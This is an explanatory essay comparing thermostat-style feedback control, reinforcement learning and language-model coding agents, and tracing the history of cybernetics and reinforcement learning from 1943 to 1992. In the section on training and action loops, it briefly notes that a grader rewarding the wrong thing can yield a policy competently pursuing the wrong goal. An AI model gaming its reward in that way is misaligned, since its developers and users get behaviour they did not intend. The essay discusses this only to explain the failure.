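# Cybernetic feedback control, reinforcement learning and AI agents: what they share, where they differ, and what the history is worth to AI safety

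## Feedback loops, reinforcement learners and AI agents: the basic ideas

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback, in which the result of a system's action influences what the system does next. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues took the name in the 1940s from the Greek word for a steersman, who watches where the ship is heading and adjusts the rudder. Control theory is the branch of engineering that designs feedback loops for furnaces, aircraft and power stations. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An AI agent, as most people now use the term, is a language model that other software calls repeatedly while the model edits files, runs commands and receives the results.

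Feedback controllers, reinforcement learners and AI agents all act, observe and adjust, but it is less clear how much follows from that. Many results about stability and failure may carry over to a language-model agent if it is a feedback controller in the engineer's sense, but they could make the agent seem safer than it is if the likeness is mostly a matter of vocabulary.

### One turn of a thermostat

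Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the first chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a household thermostat on a cold morning. It is 50°F outside, and the thermostat is set to 55°F until 6 a.m., when the setting changes to 65°F. The thermostat senses the room temperature, compares it with 65°F, and opens the gas valve because the room is about ten degrees too cold. The furnace supplies heat faster than the walls lose it, so the room warms. The thermostat keeps sensing the temperature, and when the room is slightly above 65°F, the furnace goes off. The room then cools slowly to slightly below 65°F and the furnace lights again. This cycle repeats all day.

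The 65°F setting is the **set point**, or reference. The difference between the set point and the measured temperature is the **error signal**, which has a size (ten degrees) and a direction (too cold). The furnace and the house together are the **plant**, the system being controlled. Heat leaking out through the walls is a **disturbance**, an outside influence that pushes the temperature away from the set point. The rule "on when too cold, off when too warm" is the control law, and because it acts against the error, the arrangement is **negative feedback**. Engineers call a controller a **regulator** if it holds a quantity steady and a tracking system if it follows a moving reference, as an autopilot does when it follows a glide path down to a runway.

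A thermostat regulates only what its sensor measures, which may not be what the household cares about. If the thermostat is in a living room with a fire burning, the study can get very cold while the reading stays at the right temperature. Pearson retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch was dangerously hot.

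### Open loops, and loops that make things worse

A controller that doesn't use the measurement is **open-loop**. The same chapter compares open-loop and closed-loop control on a car's cruise control, where each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill slope takes away 5 mph. The open-loop controller divides the desired speed by ten to get the throttle angle. For 65 mph it sets 6.5 degrees, which is right on the flat. On a 1% slope the car does 60 mph, and the controller doesn't correct the error because it doesn't use the speedometer reading.

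The **closed-loop** controller sets the throttle to the gap between desired and actual speed times ten, a multiplier called the gain. The same slope now slows the car by about 0.05 mph instead of 5. Feedback also reduces the effect of errors in the designer's model of the plant. If the engine is a tenth weaker than the designer thought, the open-loop car loses 6.5 mph and the closed-loop car about 0.07. But this controller opens the throttle only when there is some error, so even on the flat the car settles about 0.6 mph below 65. A higher gain would shrink that shortfall, so it is tempting to keep raising the gain.

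A shower that responds slowly shows how delay can destabilize a feedback loop. The water is cold, so the bather turns up the heat. Nothing changes at first because the hot water is still in the pipe, so the bather turns it up more. When the hot water arrives, it is too hot. The bather turns it well down, and after another delay the water is too cold. Each correction suited the temperature when the bather made it, but the temperature had changed by the time the correction took effect. A correction that arrives late enough pushes in the same direction as the error, so feedback intended to be negative amplifies the swings.

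The mathematician Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, works out where the trouble starts. Suppose the temperature changes at a rate equal to minus *k* times the error *d* seconds earlier, where *k* stands for how hard the bather corrects and *d* for the delay. Only the product *kd* matters:

- Below about 0.37 (1/*e*), the water settles at the right temperature without overshooting.
- Between 0.37 and about 1.57 (π/2), it swings from hot to cold, but the swings die away.
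- Above 1.57, the swings grow.

With a five-second delay in the pipe, a bather who corrects by 7% of the error per second will settle at a comfortable temperature, but one who corrects by a third of it per second never will. The second bather's shower lacks **stability**, which is the property of staying near an intended condition, or returning to it, after a disturbance. Delay is not the only cause of instability in practice. A public-address system with the amplifier too high squeals for a related reason, as sound from the speakers re-enters the microphone and is amplified again. In the University of Cambridge's *Process Control*, a laboratory exercise on a shower heater, engineering students see that more gain improves control up to a point and that late measurements can make the loop unstable.

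### Learning from reward

A thermostat responds only to the present error. Pearson compares this kind of control to driving in thick fog, with only the road right in front of the car in view. It works for room temperature but does badly when the best action now pays off much later, which is the problem reinforcement learning addresses.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its **state** is whether its battery is high or low. Its **actions** are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. After each action, the **environment** (reinforcement learning's term for the plant) returns the next state and a **reward**, which is a single number. The robot gets one point per can, and minus three if its battery dies and someone has to rescue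 it. The cycle then repeats from the new state.

A **policy** is the rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "search when high, recharge when low". Comparing policies requires adding up rewards over time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the **discount factor**, a number between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a can collected one step from now counts as 0.9 of a can collected now, a can collected two steps from now counts as 0.81, and collecting one can per step forever adds up to ten. The **value function** gives the expected total discounted reward from each state under a given policy.

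A made-up example shows why the discount factor matters. Suppose searching brings in two cans a step and waiting brings in one. Suppose also that a search on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and a search on a low battery strands the robot half the time. On a low battery, the immediate reward is 1 for waiting, 0 for recharging and, on average, minus 0.5 for searching. With a discount factor of 0, only the next reward counts, so waiting is best. With the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 10, but recharging and going back to searching is worth about 12.4, so recharging is best.

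The robot's designer could calculate those values because the probabilities were given. A learner usually has to estimate them from experience. Sutton and Barto explain one way to do this using noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The program keeps a table with an estimated chance of winning from each position, starting most of them at 0.5. If it moves from a position rated 0.5 to one rated 0.7, the earlier estimate was probably too low, so the program raises it by a small fraction of the gap, say to 0.52. The gap between the earlier estimate and the value implied by the next reward and next state is called a **temporal-difference error**.

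Reward differs from a thermostat's error signal, which shows the direction of the correction needed. A reward of 2 measures how good the outcome was, but does not show whether another action would have earned 5. Sutton and Barto call this evaluative feedback, in contrast to the instructive feedback of a teacher who supplies the right answer. A reinforcement learner therefore has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions that look worse than the best one it knows.

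### A language model in a loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers have to write a **harness**, the surrounding software that runs tools for the model and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool, such as a command to list files. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

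Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the same cycle for its own software. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* takes as its example a user who asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file. (A test, here, is a small program that checks whether other code does what it should.)

1. Claude calls for a test run. Three tests fail.
2. It calls for the contents of the code file and the test file, and the harness returns them.
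3. It edits the code and runs the tests again. All three pass.
4. It writes a short closing message with no tool request, so the loop ends.

A coding agent that receives test results resembles a thermostat. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the codebase as the plant, the model as the regulator and the test results as the feedback. That seems right as a description of how the parts are connected. But a thermostat has a part that compares the temperature with the set point, and the coding agent has no component built to do this. Its set point is a sentence in the prompt, and whatever comparison takes place happens inside the model. The comparison may not happen at all. The paper describes "feedback blindness", in which an agent receives the failure report and then produces its old plan again. The agent's behaviour is then open-loop, even though the harness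 feeds the test results back to the model.

The stopping condition is also different. In the basic loop, the agent stops when the model produces a message without a tool request, whether or not the tests pass. Developers can also set a limit. Anthropic notes that a cap of two tool-using turns would have ended the example before the edit, and that there is no cap by default.

### Two loops that are easy to confuse

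Nothing in the loop Bolin describes scores the agent's work, and nothing in it changes the model. The prompt gets longer and that is all. Yet companies do train such models with reinforcement learning, and in training there is a reward and the model does change. So there are two loops:

> **Training loop:** policy acts → grader assigns reward → learning algorithm changes the policy → *changed* policy acts
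>
> **Action loop:** policy acts → environment changes → result comes back as an observation → *same* policy acts

An ordinary thermostat has only the action loop. An engineer designed its control law, which stays fixed. Pearson mentions newer thermostats that add a second, slower loop by using a motion detector to learn when people are at home and shifting the set point to match. The noughts-and-crosses program runs both loops together, revising its table as it plays. *Comparative analysis of machine learning methods for active flow control* (2022) describes the same general arrangement for engineers, with a learning algorithm improving the controller while the controller works on the plant. For a language-model agent, the loops usually run at different times and in different places, with training at the company and the action loop later on a customer's machine.

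The same information can play different parts in training and in use. During training, a developer can turn "all three tests pass" into a reward, and the learning algorithm then makes the behaviour that produced it more likely. When the agent runs on a customer's machine, the same words are only text in its prompt. An agent that reads an error message and does better on its next attempt has adjusted, but the adjustment depends on text in the prompt and is lost in a new session that starts without that text.

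People who write about agents in cybernetic terms sometimes overlook the difference between the loop that runs during a task and the loop that trains the policy. Wang and colleagues call reinforcement learning "in essence, a special case of cybernetics", arguing that interaction, reward and policy update together make up one sense-compute-act cycle. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat retraining and reward models as a separate level that governs the policy. That description is more useful because faults in the two loops need different repairs. If the grader rewards the wrong thing, training can produce a policy that competently pursues the wrong thing, and better feedback during the task may only help it do so. If the policy is fine but the harness drops an error message, the harness is the first thing to fix.

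### A dictionary, and two false friends

Researchers in both fields have long known that they use different words for the same things. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the matching terms for readers who know only one field, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) gives the symbols as well. Both papers match reward with cost, with the sign reversed. Most of the first two columns in the table below come from these papers, but the last two rows do not. Those rows pair terms that a newcomer could easily mistake for equivalents. The agent column is looser because nobody has standardised its terms.

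| Control theory | Reinforcement learning | Language-model agent | How well control and reinforcement learning match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Agent | Model plus harness | Close |
| Control law | Policy | The model's rule for producing output from a prompt | Close |
| Plant | Environment | Codebase, computer, websites | Close |
| Control signal | Action | Tool request or message | Close |
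| Measured state | State or observation | Prompt, including tool results | Close |
| Disturbance | Often implicit in the environment's randomness | A changed file, a tool that breaks | Partial |
| Cost | Reward with the sign reversed | None in the action loop | Exact, apart from sign |
| Cost-to-go (total future cost) | Value function | No explicit counterpart | Exact, apart from sign |
| Set point | Reward | The user's instruction | **Loose** |
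| Error signal | Temporal-difference error | A failed test, an error message | **Loose** |

Set points and rewards both define what counts as good for a system, and a designer can write a set point into a reward. In *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019), the learner's reward depends on how closely a motor follows its reference path. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) gives the usual formula, a penalty equal to the squared distance from the desired state. But not every reward can be written as a set point. A room at 65°F needs no further warming, while for the can-collecting robot, more cans are always better.

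The other loose pair is more misleading, because both names contain the word "error". A thermostat's error is the gap between the actual temperature and the target, while a temporal-difference error is the gap between a prediction and what followed. If the robot's value estimates already allow in full for a dead battery and a rescue, the temporal-difference error is zero when the battery dies, even though the robot is stuck in a corridor. A room at 40°F has a large thermostat error even if the temperature was predicted exactly. The thermostat's error also determines its next action, whereas the temporal-difference error is used to update the learner's estimates.

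The exact entries rest on equations, and a proof establishes them for any system that meets its assumptions, but it can't show whether a given language-model agent meets them. Historical documents can show what the early cyberneticists claimed and who borrowed from whom. This helps correct false accounts of where ideas came from, but it doesn't make an old claim true of a new machine. Experiments show what particular controllers and models did under chosen conditions. Incident reports from systems in use show that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but they are poor evidence of how often, because people rarely report that nothing went wrong. Published arguments about whether cybernetic language helps AI safety work have to draw on all these kinds of evidence, and are about as reliable as the evidence they use.

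## What the historical documents show, 1943 to 1992

Citations, acknowledgements and the inventors' own recollections point to a looser historical connection between cybernetics and reinforcement learning than their shared vocabulary suggests. Two inventions can resemble each other because one inventor borrowed from the other, because both learned from the same older source, or because they worked separately on similar problems. Later writers can also notice a likeness that neither inventor knew about. The historical documents help to tell these cases apart.

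### The 1943 paper

People built feedback devices long before anyone had a theory of them. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, traces them to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. His water clock needed a steady flow, so he kept the water in its tank at a constant level, much as the float does in a toilet cistern. By the 1930s engineers were using feedback in steam engines and telephone amplifiers. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that cybernetics began by generalising the idea of feedback as far as it would go.

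During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would use tracking data to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it, so that gunners could aim there. Pickering writes that the project was not a success, but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. Cybernetics also drew on physiology, through Arturo Rosenblueth. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* describes him as the chief collaborator of Walter Cannon, who had coined the word "homeostasis" for the way a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady.

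Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, set out to classify behaviour without looking inside the thing that behaves. They considered only its input, meaning outside events that change it, and its output, meaning the changes it makes in its surroundings. Their classification then splits one branch at a time:

1. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside. A thrown stone is passive.
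2. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. Otherwise it is random.
3. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify the movement while it is under way. A frog striking at a fly gets no such signals, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from eye to brain to muscle.
4. Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object acts on where the goal is going to be. An amoeba merely follows a source, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be.

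In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague and even "operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they thought nobody could describe voluntary action without it. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water, for example, chooses to drink without choosing which muscles to contract in which order. Among machines, they classed a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful, but not a roulette wheel or a clock. A clock's movement is orderly, but it isn't directed towards a final condition.

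At the end of the paper they tightened the definition of "teleological", an old philosophical word meaning directed towards an end. They proposed that teleological behaviour is purposeful behaviour controlled by the difference between the object's present state and the final state that counts as its purpose. In a thermostat, this difference is the error signal. The definition avoids a standard complaint against teleology, that it makes a future event the cause of a present one. On their account, the torpedo turns because of the error it detects at that moment, and the later explosion plays no part in causing the turn.

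The paper also describes how feedback can go wrong. If a machine that steers towards a moving light badly overshoots when the light moves, it receives a stronger stimulus from the other side, turns back harder, and may overshoot by more. The swings grow and the machine misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with a patient whose cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is diseased. The patient seems normal at rest, but when the patient carries a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

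The analogy was useful because it suggested something physiologists could test. The likeness itself is weaker evidence than it seems. Long delays, high gain and poor damping can all produce growing swings, so two systems that oscillate in the same way may have different faults.

The classification has a branch for prediction but none for learning. Rosenblueth and colleagues mentioned learning only when imagining a robot animal made of metal and vacuum tubes, and they expected its learning and memory to be "quite rudimentary". Their paper explains how a cat or a torpedo corrects its course during a chase, which corresponds to an AI agent's action loop, but not how either could get better at chasing, which corresponds to the training loop.

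### Whether feedback is enough for purpose

By 1950, Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) had brought the 1943 paper's ideas to a large readership. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) called the paper "highly original and provocative" but criticised its definitions. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor noted that, by this definition, a still object "behaves" if other things move around it.

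A more damaging objection concerned how an observer who sees only a thing's outward behavior could decide which of its end states count as goals. A clockwork toy that runs into a wall and stops has reached a definite relation to the wall, but hardly anyone would say it was trying to. Taylor argued that it is hard to identify a lifeless machine's goal without tacitly relying on the purposes of the people who made it or use it.

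Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that there seemed to be little in their paper to which Taylor did "not emphatically object". Their best argument was an example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* reprints. A car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. Rosenblueth and Wiener thought that scientists must be able to recognise a purpose from the act if they are to use the word "purpose" at all.

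The example is hard to answer if we consider only one chase. But if a driver chasing an enemy sees at the last moment that the man in the road is a stranger, the driver will probably brake, while a device that steers by the outline of a human body will not. The two cars chase their target in the same way but differ in what would make them give up the chase. An observer would have to vary the circumstances to find this difference, but wouldn't have to look inside the cars.

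Rosenblueth and Wiener had also criticized Taylor for offering no account of purpose himself. Taylor accepted the criticism and supplied one, based on what an agent wants and what it believes will bring that about. He used "belief" broadly enough to say that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor also pointed out that the cyberneticists' thesis was not new. The philosopher R. B. Perry had reviewed a nearly identical one in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples.

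The philosopher Hans Jonas objected on other grounds in 1953. He distinguished having a purpose from serving one. A torpedo senses and steers, but it serves the purpose of the navy that fires it, and hitting or missing makes no difference to the torpedo itself. An animal pursues food because it must keep its body working to exist, whereas a machine still exists when it is switched off. Jonas thought that feedback connected perception to movement but left out the need that makes an animal care about the result. His distinction seems sound as an account of how organisms differ from torpedoes, but it is less useful for predicting behaviour, because a torpedo can sink a ship without having any needs.

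Israel Scheffler, another philosopher, objected in 1959 that people search for things that don't exist, such as a fountain of youth, whereas the 1943 definition of purpose requires a relation to some actual object or event. A control engineer could easily answer that a thermostat set to 90°F in a house that can never get that warm is still governed by the gap between 90°F and the reading. The set point is inside the device and needn't match anything outside. But this answer depends on looking inside the device, which the 1943 definition was meant to avoid.

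In *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, Wimsatt (1970) observed that critics such as Taylor and Scheffler had aimed mainly at the cyberneticists' method of studying things only from the outside and at their choice of the word "teleological". Both sides had accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. Many philosophers of that period, including Ernest Nagel and Richard Braithwaite, tried to translate talk of goals into ordinary causal language. Larry Wright and Charles Taylor resisted such translations. Wright proposed that a creature acts for the sake of a goal if it acts as it does because acting that way tends to bring the goal about. Philosophers of biology still disagree about purpose. Some now ground it in the way an organism's activities keep the organism going, which is close to Jonas's view, and others start from how an organism responds to the opportunities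 in its surroundings.

The philosophical question remains open, but the 1943 paper identified a kind of behaviour that people can test for. **Outcome-regulated behaviour** changes when its results fall short of an aim, so that different routes lead to the same end. Taylor and Jonas could both have agreed that the torpedo shows it and still kept their objections, because the term implies nothing about desire or need.

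### Wiener's line between correction and learning

Wiener later gave learning a larger role than he had in 1943. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a book for general readers, he distinguished two ways a system can use its past results. If it uses them only as numbers for correcting its performance, it has "the simple feedback of the control engineers". If the results can "change the general method and pattern of performance", Wiener wrote, the process may well be called learning; he also called it policy-feedback. For example, an animal learning a maze has to register whether its whole plan succeeded and be able to change that plan.

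Wiener's second example was the anti-aircraft problem. No predictor could anticipate a pilot who dodged arbitrarily, but real pilots can't do this, because too sharp a turn would make them black out and their training gives them habits. A gun that corrected its aim by fixed rules would have simple feedback. Wiener imagined a gun that also gathered statistics on how its targets flew and used them to rewrite its own aiming rules. To his knowledge, nobody had built one. His working example was a Philips telephone exchange that recorded which numbers a subscriber called most and gave better service to those numbers.

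Wiener's division closely matches the one between the action loop and the training loop, but the boundary isn't sharp. In *Wiener on control versus learning*, a blog discussion of this passage, the blogger finds the distinction strange because control engineers now routinely design controllers that adapt. A commenter defends it by contrasting a fixed reflex with forming a new habit. In a neural network, the reflex corresponds to feedback arriving as input while the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) stay fixed, and forming a habit corresponds to changing them. But the commenter concedes that one can always treat the learner and its learning rule as a single larger system that never changes.

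Where learning takes place depends on what one counts as part of the system. By Wiener's definition, a language-model agent that switches debugging methods after a failed test has learned, even though its weights have not changed.

Wiener's category of learning is also wider than reinforcement learning. The imagined gun learns about its target from observed flight paths, without any reward. Wiener's example of an electric fence is closer to reinforcement learning. Cattle farmers can replace a heavy fence with a thin electrified wire because the pain of touching it once or twice teaches a steer to stay away.

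### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own method. *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes it at length. It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. Each unit sent the others a current that depended on its magnet's position, so a movement in one unit disturbed all four. With some settings of the connections the magnets came to rest near the centre, but with many others they swung to the ends of their range.

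When a magnet went outside its limits, a relay moved a stepping switch to its next position. The new position set the strength and direction of the currents entering the unit, using values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If the magnet was still outside its limits a few seconds later, the switch moved again. The four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 arrangements. The machine kept stepping through them until it reached one that held all four magnets within their limits. If Ashby then reversed one of the connections by hand, the search began again.

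The homeostat therefore had two feedback loops. The currents corrected the magnets from moment to moment, and the switches replaced the correction rule when it failed. Wiener discussed Ashby's work in the revised edition of 1954 and called Ashby's idea one of the great philosophical contributions of the day. He explained that a haphazardly built machine has some states that last and many that don't, so after a while an observer will find it in a lasting state and it will appear to have a purpose. He compared this with natural selection, which leaves behind well-adapted creatures that nobody intended.

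The homeostat was a limited learner. It kept no record of which settings had worked against which disturbance, so it had to search again if an old disturbance came back. It also searched only until its variables were back within their limits, and did not rank the settings that achieved this.

### The separate strands of reinforcement learning

Sutton and Barto divide the early history of reinforcement learning into two main threads, trial-and-error learning and optimal control, which researchers pursued independently. A third, smaller thread concerns temporal differences.

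The first thread starts in psychology with Edward Thorndike, who proposed in 1911 that when an animal's response to a situation brings satisfaction, the response becomes more firmly connected with that situation and so more likely to recur. Discomfort, he thought, weakens the connection. He called this the Law of Effect. As far as Sutton and Barto know, the word "reinforcement" first appeared in this context in the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that would choose an action at random when its instructions did not specify one. A "pain" signal would cancel these tentative choices and a "pleasure" signal would make them permanent.

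Inventors built such machines too. In 1933 Thomas Ross made one that found its way through a simple maze and stored the path in its switch settings. Claude Shannon's mechanical mouse Theseus, shown in 1952, also learned a maze by trial and error, though its memory was in relays under the floor. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter gave a version of his "mechanical tortoise" a simple form of learning in 1951. This part of the history does involve cybernetics. Shannon demonstrated a maze-solving machine at one of the cyberneticists' conferences in 1951, and Wiener recommended Walter's book to readers.

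Work on trial-and-error learning then nearly stopped. B. G. Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a trial-and-error learner on a digital computer in 1954, but by 1955 they had turned to pattern recognition. Others, such as Frank Rosenblatt, kept writing about reward and punishment while building systems that learned from examples labelled with the right answers, a method called supervised learning. Sutton and Barto attribute part of the later neglect of trial-and-error learning to confusion between the two methods. Pickering describes another change in the 1950s, the rise within computer science of symbolic AI, which modelled the brain as a thinker, whereas the cyberneticists modelled it as always acting on the world through feedback.

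Optimal control has a different origin. In the mid-1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman extended nineteenth-century work by Hamilton and Jacobi to develop **dynamic programming**, a method for choosing a sequence of actions. Suppose a driver at town A can reach B in two hours or C in one, and the destination is one hour beyond B and four hours beyond C. Dynamic programming works backward from the destination. It first gives B a remaining time of one hour and C a remaining time of four, then compares the total times from A. The route through B takes three hours and the route through C takes five, so B is the better choice even though C is nearer. The remaining times are a value function, with time to minimize in place of reward to maximize.

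Dynamic programming needs a model of the environment and works backwards from the goal, whereas a learner has no model and must learn from events in the order they happen. Sutton and Barto think this difference helps explain why people were so slow to connect dynamic programming with learning, though they give more weight to the two subjects' separate disciplines and different goals. They add that Shannon's ideas on computer chess may have influenced Bellman, but they know of no evidence for it.

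In the 1960s some control engineers took up trial-and-error learning, and the phrase "reinforcement learning" first appeared in the engineering literature, used by M. D. Waltz, K. S. Fu, Jerry Mendel and others. In Britain, Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, one for each position, with coloured beads inside for the possible moves. He drew a bead at random to choose each move, then added or removed beads after the game according to the result. With R. A. Chambers, Michie then applied a related program, BOXES, to the control problem of balancing a pole hinged to a moving cart. The only feedback was a signal that the pole had fallen or the cart had reached the end of its track. Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith had used the same task in 1964, but their system learned from a teacher who could already balance the pole.

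### Klopf's maximisers and the pole balancer

Sutton and Barto credit Harry Klopf, who worked for the US Air Force, with doing more than anyone else to revive trial-and-error learning in AI. Klopf thought that researchers who concentrated on supervised learning had lost sight of the drive to get something from the environment. His 1972 theory also broke with the tradition of Cannon and Ashby, in which an organism acts to restore an equilibrium. Klopf proposed that the parts of an adaptive system seek a maximum, and called this **heterostasis** to contrast it with homeostasis.

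Klopf applied the idea to single nerve cells. In his theory, excitatory signals act as rewards for a cell and inhibitory signals as punishments. If a cell fires and excitation follows, the connections that helped make it fire grow stronger. The theory treats each cell as a small pleasure-seeker and holds that the brain's intelligence comes from very many of them. Unlike a homeostat, the cell has no level of excitation at which it stops seeking more.

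In 1979 Sutton and Barto were working on a project at the University of Massachusetts to explore Klopf's theory and identify which of its ideas mattered. In the preface to the first edition of their textbook, in 1998, they recalled that the most neglected idea turned out to be the simplest, "a learning system that wants something" and adapts its behaviour to maximise a special signal. Like others, they had assumed that early researchers in cybernetics and AI had worked this idea out thoroughly, but they found that it "had been explored only slightly".

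Their account is good evidence of what they themselves believed in 1979, but weaker evidence of what other people had explored before then, because founders of a field have some reason to think that little came before them. Their later history lists much earlier work, including STeLLA, a little-known trial-and-error learner that John Andreae developed in New Zealand. But most of these efforts were isolated, and several of the researchers soon moved on. "Only slightly" seems fair if it means that nobody had built a sustained line of research on the idea.

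Their best-known early demonstration was a program that learned to balance Michie and Chambers's pole, which Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published in 1983. The program received the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. It sorted each combination of these measurements into one of 162 boxes and learned, for each box, whether to push the cart left or right. *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, by Barto, Sutton and Watkins, describes one part of the program that held the policy and chose the pushes, and another, the critic, that learned to predict failure.

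The critic was there because the failure signal comes too late to be much use. The push that caused the pole to fall may have happened many steps earlier. After some falls, the critic learns to give bad ratings to the states that tend to come just before one. A push that takes the cart from a well-rated state into a badly rated one then counts against that push while the pole is still up. This gives the policy feedback at every step instead of only when the pole falls. With more experience, the critic also learns to give bad ratings to states that come earlier before a fall.

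Balancing a pole is a regulation task, and a control engineer would normally solve it with an error signal. The controller would measure the pole's tilt from upright and push the cart to reduce it. The 1983 learner also received the tilt, but only as part of the label on a box. Its inputs did not specify that upright was the target or which way to push when the pole leaned left, so it had to learn both from failures alone. Once trained, it could behave much like a designed regulator, which is a reason to be cautious about using a system's behavior to infer how it works or where it came from.

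### Reinforcement learning presented to control engineers

Sutton, Barto and Ronald Williams (1991) presented *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* at the American Control Conference in Boston that June, and a magazine for control engineers printed it the following April. The paper begins with a distinction its audience knew, between control problems where the designer has a reference to follow and those where the aim is to make some quantity as large or as small as possible and there may be no reference. Its example is a robot that walks on two legs. A designer may be unable to specify the right path for each limb, but can still specify that the robot should move forward, stay upright and avoid damage.

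Engineers already had adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves when the designer lacks a good model of the plant (the system being controlled). Nearly all of these were designed to make the plant follow a reference signal. The few adaptive methods for optimal control were mostly indirect, meaning that the controller estimated a model of the plant and recomputed the best actions from it at each step, which took a lot of computation. Sutton and colleagues offered reinforcement learning as a direct method that skips the model and needs less computation.

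Their main exhibit was Q-learning, which Chris Watkins had introduced in a 1989 thesis. The learner keeps an estimate, Q, for each pair of a state and an action. The estimate is of the total discounted reward that follows if the learner takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it applies this rule:

> new Q = old Q + step size × (reward + discount factor × best Q in the next state − old Q)

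Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the best estimate in the next state is 10. This suggests a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is 5 more than the old estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.5 to 5.5. The rule uses dynamic programming's relation between the value of one state and the value of the next, but it takes the next state from experience, so it doesn't need a model of the environment. Watkins had proved that the estimates converge to the true values if the learner keeps trying every action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

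The proof covered only a table with a separate entry for every pair. Large problems need a neural network or some other approximation, and Sutton and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how far the guarantee extended to approximations, even simple linear ones.

"Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control" traces the roots of reinforcement learning to experimental psychology and early learning-control work, citing a 1970 chapter by Mendel and R. W. McLaren for the latter. Despite the "is" in its title, the paper presents optimal control as a connection rather than an origin, and qualifies that connection with "perhaps" in the closing sentence. It argues that reinforcement learning solves a problem control engineers would recognise, which could be true whatever the history of reinforcement learning.

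Some control theorists were interested. In 1996 Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis published a book on combining dynamic programming with neural networks, which they named "neurodynamic programming". The book is poor evidence for the influence of the 1991 paper, which cites earlier work by the same two men on a related form of dynamic programming. The 1991 paper's title describes reinforcement learning as a kind of optimal control. By 2018 Sutton and Barto instead counted all work on optimal control as, in a sense, work in reinforcement learning, though they granted that this felt "a little unnatural" for methods that need complete knowledge of the system.

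### Which links hold

| Link | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-aircraft prediction to the 1943 paper | Documented | Wiener and Bigelow worked on both |
| Cannon's homeostasis to the 1943 paper | Documented | Rosenblueth had worked with Cannon |
| Animal psychology to reinforcement learning | Documented | Sutton and colleagues name it as a root |
| 1960s learning control to the 1983 pole balancer | Documented | Barto, Sutton and Anderson took over Michie and Chambers's task |
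| Klopf to Sutton and Barto | Documented | The project they joined was about Klopf's theory |
| Witten's 1977 learning rule and Sutton and Barto's | Independent | They found Witten's paper in 1981, as they were finishing their own method |
| Q-learning and a 1989 method by Jalali and Ferguson | Independent | Sutton and colleagues state it |
| Samuel's 1959 draughts program and Sutton and Barto's early temporal-difference work | Drawn afterwards | They recognised the relationship only later |
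| Dynamic programming and the 1983 critic | Drawn afterwards | Barto and colleagues worked out the relation in later papers |
| Ashby's homeostat and the pole balancer | Resemblance only | Both change their rule when a variable leaves its limits |

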